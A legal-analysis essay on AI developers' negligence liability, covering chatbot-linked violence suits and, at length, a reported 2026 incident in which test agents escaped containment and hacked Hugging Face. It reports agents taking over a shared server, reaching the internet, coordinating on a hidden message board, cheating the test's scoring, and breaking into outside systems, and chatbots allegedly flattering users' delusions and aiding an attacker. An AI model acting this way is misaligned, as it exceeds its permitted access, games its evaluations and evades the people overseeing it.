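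Anyone can strip the safeguards from open weights, so testing only the version with safeguards doesn't show what criminals could do with the model. Before posting the weights, a developer should try to remove the safeguards itself and measure how dangerous the result is. If it is very dangerous, the developer can remove hazardous material from the training data or keep the weights private. Whoever modified the model shares the fault, and so may a website that kept distributing the modified version after learning what it was for. Modification doesn't automatically excuse the original developer, because easy modification is one of the main reasons for caution before an open release.

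When someone steals a model's weights, the precaution at issue is security, such as limiting who can copy the files and raising an alarm when a large transfer begins. The thief is at fault, along with anyone he sells the files to, and perhaps a cloud company that ignored a known security flaw. A developer guards a dangerous model's weights largely because thieves might misuse them, so their crimes usually won't excuse careless security. But the plaintiff must still show that reasonable security would have stopped this thief. It would probably have stopped a disgruntled employee with a memory stick, but it might not have stopped a foreign intelligence service prepared to spend years on the theft. Even if reasonable security would have failed, a developer that discovered the theft and told nobody could be liable for harm that a prompt report would have prevented.

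### Whether the attacker would have succeeded anyway

A developer that can't blame the criminal will often argue that its model made no difference. An OpenAI spokesperson said of the Florida State University shooting that ChatGPT gave factual answers "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" (Gold, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*, 2026).

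In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence claims over chatbots and violence to depend on causation. If the missing precaution was a refusal, the jury must decide what the attacker would have done if the model had refused.

A model can make an attack more likely without having caused it in the legal sense. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of every 100 would-be attackers succeed with a model's help and 40 would have succeeded with only a search engine. Then 50 of the 90 successful attacks, or 56%, happened because of the model, so it more likely than not caused any given one. If 50 would have succeeded without the model, the share falls to 40 of 90, or 44%, and the plaintiff loses. A plaintiff with only these averages has to show that the model more than doubled the chance of success.

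Evidence about the particular attacker is usually better than averages. His chat log shows what he asked and what he did with the answers. His browser history may show that he searched for the same thing for weeks and got nowhere. Experts can put his questions to a search engine and to rival models, but they need the versions available at the time, which companies may have retired. Controlled studies help if they compare a group given the model with a group given only the internet on a similar task.

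Whether the developer's carelessness caused the harm depends partly on what rival models would have done. If they would have refused, the attacker could not have got help elsewhere, and the plaintiff's case is strong. If another company's model would have answered just as carelessly, the developer can argue that its own refusal would have achieved nothing. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, courts hold both people who started them liable. That rule requires two actual fires, so it would cover an attacker who got complete instructions from two models, but probably not one who used a single model and could have used another. Carelessness across the industry may therefore protect each developer from this kind of claim, even though, under *The T.J. Hooper*, a careless custom does not set the standard of care.

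The search-engine argument is weaker against a claim that a model encouraged the attacker. A model can generate months of replies assuring a man that he is right and his mother is an enemy, while a search engine returns a list of web pages. The developer will reply that he was already ill or angry, and psychiatrists will have to say whether he would have attacked anyone without the conversations. A log showing his beliefs becoming more violent in step with the model's replies would help the plaintiff, but it wouldn't rule out an illness that was getting worse anyway.

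### Dividing the bill

Several people can be legal causes of the same injury, and juries often divide fault among them by percentage. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), an attacker injured a customer in a California bar's parking lot. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar for poor security and 5% to the customer.

Attackers seldom have any money, so it matters who pays their share. In California, each defendant at fault may have to pay all of a blameless victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own percentage of noneconomic losses, such as pain. Suppose a shooting victim has $4 million of economic losses and $6 million of noneconomic losses, and the jury puts 75% of the fault on the gunman, 20% on the developer and 5% on a relative who left the gun unlocked. If the others can't pay, the developer owes the full $4 million plus 20%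 of the $6 million, or $5.2 million.

Florida usually makes each careless defendant pay only its own percentage. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a store's parking lot, the state's Supreme Court held that the jury should not assign a share of the fault to the gunman. Under that rule, if the ratio between the developer's share and the relative's stayed at four to one, the developer would owe $8 million. Florida's legislature changed the rule in 2023, but only for suits against property owners.

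The widow of Tiru Chabba, who died in the Florida State shooting, has sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner. She alleges in her complaint that Ikner got his guns from his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, according to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026). OpenAI has good reason to argue that others deserve most of the blame, but under *Merrill Crossings* it may not be able to shift any of that blame to Ikner.

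### What the model said and what the company knew

The main pleaded cases combine two kinds of allegation. The first is about the model's output and concerns how the company designed and tested the model. It doesn't require the company to have known anything about the user. The second is about what the company knew, and concerns what its staff did after a warning about the user. A threat typed into a chat isn't enough to show that any employee knew of it.

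The Florida State suits rely mostly on what ChatGPT said. Ikner is accused of killing two people on 17 April 2025 and has pleaded not guilty. *Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a suit by one of the wounded, alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's weapons from his uploads, explained how to operate them, discussed how many victims would attract national attention and told him when the student union was busy. It also alleges that he couldn't have carried out the attack without ChatGPT, which will be hard to prove if the jury agrees that he could have found this information elsewhere.

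On the company's knowledge, the Askins plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT failed to flag or report the conversations. Their complaint quotes OpenAI's description of a system that sends plans to harm others to human reviewers, who can ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI published that description in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so the plaintiffs will have to find out what system existed in April. According to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026), the company argued in September 2026 that it could not have known what the shooter planned. As far as is publicly known, its November request to dismiss the amended suits was still undecided in December.

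*Doe v. OpenAI* contains serious allegations of both kinds. According to Doe's complaint, her former boyfriend, an entrepreneur, came to believe he had cured sleep apnea. ChatGPT allegedly rated him "a level 10 in sanity" and wrote clinical-looking reports that gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He allegedly sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues. Doe has had to reconstruct much of this from emails and documents he sent her, because she did not have his chat logs when she sued.

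Her allegations about OpenAI's knowledge are more specific. Edelson PC says that on 28 August 2025 the company deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it apologized and restored his access. In November Doe wrote to OpenAI, naming him as her stalker and asking for a permanent ban. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. He went on to threaten her, and in January 2026 police arrested him over bomb threats and an alleged assault with a deadly weapon.

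OpenAI may argue that the August flag was a false alarm that a reviewer sensibly corrected. Depending on what the reviewer saw, that could be a good defense for August, but it doesn't explain the company's silence after November. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. Doe's November letter, if genuine, is hard to reconcile with that claim.

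Doe sued on 9 April. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. The judge issued these as emergency orders, without deciding whether OpenAI was negligent. Because Doe's injuries are mainly distress and damage to her reputation, she also faces the limits on duty that apply without physical harm.

*First County Bank v. OpenAI* concerns a killing, so it avoids that problem. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. According to Legal Newsline, the bank alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". In a related federal suit, Soelberg's own estate alleges that ChatGPT told him his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. The estate also says he had struggled with alcohol after a 2018 divorce, which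 OpenAI can use to argue that he was already unwell.

The publicly reported allegations in the bank's case concern ChatGPT's responses, not a flagged account. The case is one of the coordinated ChatGPT suits, which had produced no reported ruling on OpenAI's negligence by December. The federal judge who let the son's case continue separately observed that whether ChatGPT encouraged violence toward others is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged suicide. The same design may therefore have led to one death without causing the other.

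### *Tarasoff* and the duty to warn

In August 1969 a student named Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they held him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

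In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that the parents of a woman killed by a therapy patient could sue his therapists. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger, such as by warning her or calling the police. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

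Courts and legislators have since limited *Tarasoff*. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighborhood, and he then killed one. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighborhood. Under section 43.92 of the state's Civil Code, a therapist now has a duty only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist meets that duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff* at all, which helps OpenAI in the Florida State cases.

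No American court is publicly known to have decided whether a chatbot developer has a similar duty. Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026) explains that the *Garcia* judge accepted that the company owed a duty sufficient for a negligence claim, but the person who died in that case was the user himself.

A plaintiff can point out that people confide in chatbots as they might in a therapist, and that the developer can read the conversation and close the account. The developer will answer that it has never met most of its users and has no more of a relationship with them than a telephone company has with its callers. That answer is persuasive for the great majority of users, but much less so once trained staff have read one person's messages and concluded that he may kill someone.

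As in *Weirum*, a developer may owe a duty even without a special relationship if the model itself made the user more dangerous. The developer may also owe a duty to protect a victim if it promised her that it would act and she relied on the promise, for example by not going to court.

A warning might have added little for Doe, because she already knew that her stalker was dangerous. Closing his account would have done more. She has asked the court to block him and make sure he has no new accounts, according to *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026).

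### The flagged account in Tumbler Ridge

According to a complaint described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for gun violence in June 2025, eight months before she allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI deactivated the account but did not tell the police. The company says she opened a second account, which it discovered only after the shooting.

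The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police. They say executives overruled the recommendation to protect the company's image. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the executive the plaintiffs name, took part in the decision, and denies that public relations played any role. Sam Altman has apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

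If the plaintiffs can prove that investigators recommended a report to the police, they will have strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable. Proof that executives rejected the recommendation to protect the company's image would also help show a breach. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that a report in June 2025 would probably have led to police action that prevented the attack the following February. *Thompson* is another obstacle in California if the messages didn't identify any victims. A judge might distinguish the case if the messages pointed to a particular school, since the police can protect one school more easily than a whole neighborhood.

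British Columbia has since also sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities, as Moon reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and a replacement school. According to the complaint, OpenAI's leaders decided that the messages did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. A threshold that requires imminence will miss someone who plans carefully for months, but without that requirement the company would report many more harmless people.

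### Privacy and false alarms

OpenAI has defended its decision on privacy grounds. The province replies that the company's own policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, Tom's Hardware reports. US federal law also allows, but doesn't require, many online services to give the contents of messages to US authorities in a life-threatening emergency. How far that law covers chatbots is unsettled.

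The objection still has force, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their worst thoughts, and some may stop seeking help if they fear that a stranger is reading. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading users about human review. A developer can therefore be sued both for reading too much and for doing too little with what it read. The *Tarasoff* court heard a similar objection about therapy and concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

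False alarms are a bigger problem for a developer than for a therapist because a developer has many more users. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning a killing. An automated system catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than 1% of the people it flags are planning a killing. Sending the police to all of them would terrify thousands of innocent people and might get some of them shot.

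Now suppose human reviewers clear 99% of the false alarms and keep 72 of the 90 real threats. They are left with 172 people, 42% of whom are planning a killing. Reporting those people to the police is much easier to justify, even though more than half of the reports would be mistaken.

These invented figures support a narrow duty. A developer should have to tell the police when its reviewers conclude that a user seriously threatens an identifiable person or place, and it should tell the intended victim when that is practical and likely to help. An automated flag should require only a prompt review. A developer could avoid this duty by employing no reviewers, so a jury should also be able to decide that running a large chatbot without human review is itself careless.

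## Judging a case in which the model escaped control

When a model acts outside its limits on its own, its developer can't blame a criminal for the harm, but it can still argue that nobody could have expected the model's behavior, that no reasonable precaution would have prevented it, or that negligence law doesn't cover the victim's kind of loss. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a good test of those arguments because OpenAI and outside investigators have published long reports on it.

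### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but most of the damage came from agents on a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. They got software from a shared server inside OpenAI's network.

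Starting in May, agents with impossible training tasks tried to break into the shared server, and others used it to leave one another messages, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. The table is based on the company's account.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared server | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
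| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | Investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Found the break-in, took the server offline and closed the flaws they knew about |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again through a different flaw | Resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Gathered Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems | Did not detect the attack |
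| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own network | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and linked the attack to OpenAI's agents |

Some of the July tasks may also have been impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents searched for the answers online, which led them to Hugging Face.

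They got in with login credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the internet, then exploited flaws in the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets on its live site, copied some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. Within 13 hours of taking over a single unit, they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

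Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of their findings that about 1,200 agents used the message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting it. About 700 agents took part in the attack itself, according to a complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

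OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own report. A plaintiff would want the underlying records, although a company has little reason to invent warnings it failed to act on.

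Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI told it who was responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is reassuring about the agent, but it could weaken a negligence claim, which requires damage.

### What OpenAI should have expected

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but suppose it did. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, so OpenAI's main argument against owing a duty of care would be that Hugging Face lost only money.

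On foreseeability, the jury would ask whether a reasonable developer would have expected agents to break out of a test and enter another company's computers. Hugging Face could point out that agents had already used its site in this way. On 13 May, one used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. On 26 May, others found six more and used them to create a project on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July attack, but an earlier incident can be a warning even if it is unconnected.

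OpenAI would reply that all this looks obvious only in hindsight. It concedes that some early signs could have led to an earlier response, but it may have discovered some of them only when it reviewed its records after the attack. The jury should ignore anything a reasonable company would not have known by 7 July, when the tests resumed.

One team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in May, other staff traced an alert to the tests in June, and responders found on 5 July that agents controlled the server. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. This is a weak excuse in California, where the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work and ought to pass on.

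OpenAI can also argue that the agents used previously unknown flaws, and that no group of agents was known to have attacked anyone like this before. But harm can be foreseeable even if its details are a surprise. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit security flaws, so it should not have been surprised when they found some. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also alleges in his complaint that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

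Bonta's figure of 80 incidents needs more caution. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts losses of control, not attacks on outsiders. These incidents would help Hugging Face prove foreseeability only if they happened before the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI knew or should have known about them by then.

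### The missing precautions

Hugging Face could start with the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its commercial products but left out of the tests. These are filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that can review risky actions before they happen.

OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters. It wanted to know what its models could do if someone defeated the filters, and it could not learn that from a model that refused every hacking task. The lack of the other two safeguards is harder to justify. An instruction to leave outside systems alone would still let a model solve a task in the intended way, and a reviewing model could alert staff without interfering with the test.

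In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI could answer that nobody had run those experiments before July, and that lighter instructions were normal for research models.

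Many tests used the same password for the shared server, which is an ordinary weakness in containment. OpenAI could have given each test its own copy of the software it needed, on machines not connected to anything else. OpenAI would reply that the flaws were in another company's product and that some research needs outside software. It could also argue that perfect containment is impossible. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. But a developer needs to watch its models more closely when it can't rely as much on containment.

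OpenAI did not watch closely enough to notice agents on the internet on 8 July or the attack that followed. It discovered them only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, through an alert about their activity inside OpenAI's own network.

Hugging Face could also criticize the models' training. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. One agent, told to recreate a hidden program, exploited a security flaw to reach the original and copied it. It was rewarded, which made similar behavior more likely. But OpenAI had been trying to catch such cheating for years, and Hugging Face would struggle to prove that any particular change to the training would have prevented the attack.

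The best precaution for Hugging Face to argue that OpenAI should have taken is a short delay before restarting the tests on 7 July. OpenAI had just discovered that its test agents controlled a server they were only supposed to download from. A reasonable developer would have found out what the agents had been doing there before running more of them, and some OpenAI staff already knew part of this.

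Suppose that a week's delay and a proper investigation would have cost $300,000, and that a break-in at another company would do $5 million of damage (both figures are invented). Under the Hand formula, the delay was worth its cost if it reduced the chance of a break-in by more than 6 percentage points. A reduction that large seems likely so soon after a serious compromise. The usual arguments about lost sales and delayed benefits to the public are also weak here, because OpenAI wasn't planning to release the research model and was already selling GPT-5.6.

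OpenAI would say that it did respond. Within two days, it closed the flaws it had found, removed the shared password from new tests and told the server software's maker about the problem. A jury might accept that as reasonable from people working quickly with incomplete information, and would be more likely to if the tests had been urgent.

Hugging Face could not use the controls OpenAI added after the incident to prove negligence, because California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using a defendant's later safety measures that way. The rule exists because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix problems. It may not cover a report analyzing what went wrong, and many American courts admit such reports.

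### Similar incidents at other laboratories

OpenAI's public defense is that every major laboratory has the same problem. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. The Canadian company Cohere said that an Alibaba model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

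These incidents help OpenAI somewhat, because if several expert companies lost control of models despite serious efforts, a jury may conclude that losing control doesn't always mean someone was careless. But a whole industry can take too little care, as the tug owners did in *The T.J. Hooper*. Evidence that other careful laboratories would also have resumed testing within two days of such a compromise would help OpenAI more than evidence that their models escaped too.

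Other companies' incidents can also work against OpenAI by showing that the danger was known. But Anthropic made its disclosure after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could not have learned from it in time.

### Cause and loss

If OpenAI had kept the tests off, its agents would not have attacked Hugging Face that week. OpenAI would argue that a short delay would only have postponed the attack, because nobody knew about the second flaw. To answer this, Hugging Face would have to show what an investigation would have uncovered. It could point out that when responders looked properly on 20 July, they needed only hours to find and disable 311 of the stores agents were using for messages. An alarm on 8 July would also have left about three days to stop the agents before they broke in.

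OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault, since its own flaws let the agents spread. In California, a victim's carelessness reduces its compensation in proportion, so if a jury put 10% of the fault on Hugging Face, the company's award would fall by 10%. The maker of the shared server's software might also bear some of the fault.

The claim is weakest on loss. Hugging Face presumably spent heavily on investigating the attack, replacing credentials and checking its systems, but OpenAI's report describes copied data and stolen credentials rather than damage to machines. As in *Intel v. Hamidi*, a court might treat those costs as purely economic. Hugging Face could reply that the agents went well beyond the emails in *Hamidi*, because they ran their own programs on its machines and altered one of its private code collections. A judge could accept or reject that argument, since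 the agents didn't get the alteration into the live product.

On the published facts, a jury could well find that OpenAI was careless, but a judge might end the negligence case before a jury heard it. Hugging Face might do better under California's computer-crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, which lets the owner of a computer sue an intruder and recover the reasonable cost of checking whether the system was altered. But the intruder must have acted knowingly, which negligence doesn't require.

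### Why a developer can't blame the model

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred the defense that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. OpenAI therefore couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agents decided to attack on their own.

The section removes an excuse but doesn't make anyone liable. In the earlier example, a model hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. The bank's customers must still prove that the developer should have expected theft of that general kind, that it skipped a reasonable precaution, and that the precaution would have prevented their loss. The developer can dispute each of these points and argue that someone else was at fault, such as a user who switched off a warning.

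Courts will have to separate the forbidden argument, that the model chose to do it, from the permitted argument about foreseeability, that no reasonable developer would have expected a model to do it. A clever lawyer can make one sound like the other, but a judge could distinguish them by the evidence behind them. Earlier test results and what other developers knew are evidence of what a company should have expected, while the fact that nobody told the model to attack shows only that the model acted autonomously.

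The section may change few results in negligence cases. If a developer should have taken care because its model might escape, the escape would be an odd reason to excuse the developer. The section is more valuable for stopping defendants from confusing juries with the idea that a model is a separate wrongdoer.

### Inferring carelessness from the escape

Most victims of an escaped model won't have a detailed report from its developer. A hospital might know only that a company's AI agents wrecked its servers. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", sometimes lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident alone.

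In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an English warehouse and hit a man in the street. He couldn't show how it had happened, but the court held that he didn't need to, because barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless.

In California, the plaintiff must show that this kind of accident doesn't usually happen without carelessness, that the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and that the plaintiff didn't cause it himself. If the plaintiff shows all three, the jury must presume the defendant was careless unless the defendant produces evidence of care. If the defendant does, the jury weighs all the evidence and may still infer carelessness from the accident itself.

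The hospital could easily prove control if the agents were running on the developer's own test machines, but it would have much more trouble if they ran on an open-weight model that someone else had downloaded and retrained.

The harder question is whether agents usually escape because of carelessness. Developers can't fully predict a model's behavior, so even a careful developer's model may misbehave. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents escape in 1 of every 1,000 careful tests and 10 of every 1,000 careless ones. Carelessness would make an escape ten times as likely, which seems like enough for the hospital to win.

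How strongly an escape suggests carelessness depends on how common carelessness is. Suppose models escape in 0.1% of careful tests and 1% of careless ones. If 5% of tests are careless, 100,000 tests will produce 95 escapes from careful tests and 50 from careless ones. Only 34% of the escapes come from careless tests, so an escape alone doesn't prove carelessness. If half of all tests are careless, the figure rises to 91%. Nobody yet has reliable figures for real laboratories, so judges have good reason to hesitate before applying *res ipsa loquitur* to escapes in general.

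The inference of negligence is stronger when the hospital can describe the accident more specifically. A careful developer's agents might slip past a barrier for ten minutes, but a careful developer is much less likely to let hundreds of agents attack another company for two days without noticing. In the second case, the jury infers poor supervision from the length of the attack and doesn't have to decide whether anyone was at fault for the model's tendencies.

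Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", which adapts an idea from products liability. If a new car's steering suddenly fails on a straight road, the driver can often prove a defect without finding the broken part, because sound steering doesn't fail like that. Similarly, a plaintiff could rely on a model's plainly unacceptable behavior without identifying the flaw in its training. This would help victims a good deal, since even the engineers who trained a model often can't say which part of the training caused a particular act.

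Whether the careful-developer objection applies to this doctrine depends on what a court lets the jury infer. In the car case, the jury infers a defect, and a manufacturer is liable for a badly made part however careful it was. If a court treated a model's misbehavior the same way, the objection would be irrelevant, but the court would be imposing strict liability. If the jury has to infer carelessness, both the objection and the arithmetic about escapes apply in full.

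A sensible compromise would be to require the developer to explain how it trained, tested and supervised the model when the model does something seriously wrong, such as hacking or fraud, because only the developer has those records. A developer with a good explanation could still win, so misbehavior alone wouldn't make a careful company liable. The plaintiff would still have to show that the behavior was a malfunction. An agent that hacks into a hospital's computers during an unrelated test has clearly malfunctioned, but one that bluffs in a negotiation may be doing what its user wanted.

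### Older cases about escapes

Courts were deciding cases about the escape of dangerous things long before computers existed. *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970), mentioned earlier as a case about crimes, also resembles the Hugging Face attack in that it involved an escape. Seven young offenders were on an island in Poole Harbour in the custody of three officers. According to the yacht's owners, the officers went to bed and left them unsupervised, even though five of them had escaped from custody before. The young men took one yacht and crashed it into another.

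The House of Lords held that the Home Office, the government department responsible for the officers, could owe the second yacht's owners a duty of care. The officers controlled the young men and should have known that the men would probably try to leave the island by boat. OpenAI likewise controlled its agents and had seen them break out before. A developer has less excuse than the officers in one respect, because it can stop every agent at once by switching off the machines.

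The Home Office argued that liability would make officers too cautious and so harm the rehabilitation of young offenders. Lord Reid rejected this argument, saying that public servants were made of "sterner stuff". Developers make a similar argument about safety testing.

Lord Diplock would have limited the duty to people with property nearby that escapers were likely to steal or damage while getting away. "Nearby" has no obvious meaning on the internet, so a court could instead ask which targets the agents were likely to choose. Hugging Face would qualify, because it held datasets that looked relevant to the tests and agents had gone there in May. A florist whose website the agents attacked at random would have a weaker case.

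In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to block some old mine shafts under it, and the water burst through and flooded a neighbor's mine. The mill owner himself hadn't been careless. The House of Lords still held him liable, on the principle that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land for an unusual purpose must pay if it escapes and does damage.

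Under *Rylands*, Hugging Face could win without proving carelessness, but the rule fits this case badly. English courts now treat it as protecting people's interests in land, which don't obviously include data on a server. Whether anything escaped in the required sense is also debatable, because the models' weights stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout and only the agents' instructions reached Hugging Face. California's Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Green v. General Petroleum* (1928), when an oil well blew out and covered neighboring property in oil and mud, but a court would have to extend that case a long way to cover an AI test.

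### The suits by LASST, Florida and California

Three lawsuits now rely on the attack, and only Florida's includes negligence.

| | LASST | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 1 June 2026, with a request for an injunction on 28 September | 16 November 2026 |
| Main subject | The Hugging Face attack | ChatGPT's effect on users, with the attack added later | Unsafe development and testing, including the attack |
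| Negligence? | No | Yes | No |
| Other claims | Unfair competition, based largely on the computer-crime statute | Deceptive practices, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance | Unfair competition, public nuisance |
| Money sought | Legal fees only | Damages, penalties and profits | Penalties, profits and restitution |

The first suit over the attack came from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy the company. LASST can't sue for negligence because that would require an injury of its own, and as far as it knows, no agent has ever hacked it. It also can't sue directly under the computer-crime statute,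 which gives that right to the owners of the affected computers and data.

California's Unfair Competition Law offers a way around this. It forbids unlawful business practices, so a plaintiff can use it to sue a company for breaking another law. A private plaintiff must still have lost money or property. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing officials and the public about the attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organization can sue if a company's conduct forced it to divert staff time to protect its existing mission, as long as the time wasn't spent preparing the lawsuit. LASST's theory follows that case closely, but OpenAI can question whether the three briefings were a necessary response or just ordinary work for such a group.

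LASST also has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the computer-crime statute requires. Section 1714.46, on which LASST relies, removes the excuse that the agents acted alone, but that doesn't prove anyone at OpenAI knew what they were doing. So LASST also alleges that employees or officers acted with actual knowledge or "willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The warnings in May and June are good evidence that staff knew agents were breaking into OpenAI's own server, but weaker evidence that anyone knew the agents would enter Hugging Face. The complaint also quotes some of the agents' reasoning traces, but these don't by themselves show what any employee knew.

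The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, including through its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and says it has taken several actions in response to the attack.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman six weeks before the attack. The complaint alleges negligence, among other claims, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responded that it continually trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and direct users to real help, NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported.

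In September Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by an outside party, citing the Hugging Face attack and intrusions elsewhere. National Law Review calls this request a second suit, but WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny, reports that it is part of the June case. If WIRED is right, that could be a problem for Florida, because a temporary injunction normally protects a plaintiff from the harm it is suing over. OpenAI can argue that agents hacking servers have little to do with a complaint about how ChatGPT interacts with its users. The court had not ruled on the request when the filing became public.

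California's suit deals most directly with how OpenAI tests its models. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report shows that its staff investigated alerts about the agents on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but connected the agents to the attack only on 20 July, after contacting Hugging Face.

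Bonta has practical reasons to leave out a negligence claim. The state didn't own the computers at Hugging Face, and damages for past harm wouldn't make future tests safer. A public nuisance claim lets the state ask a judge to end a danger to the community before it injures anyone. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state seek penalties without proving that anyone lost money, and also covers misleading statements about safety.

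Bonta left out a negligence claim, but he still has to argue about reasonable care. The state says that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, which is close to the comparison a jury makes under the Hand formula. OpenAI can therefore use many of the arguments it would use in a negligence case, including that these tests help it make models safer and that it acted on the problems it found.

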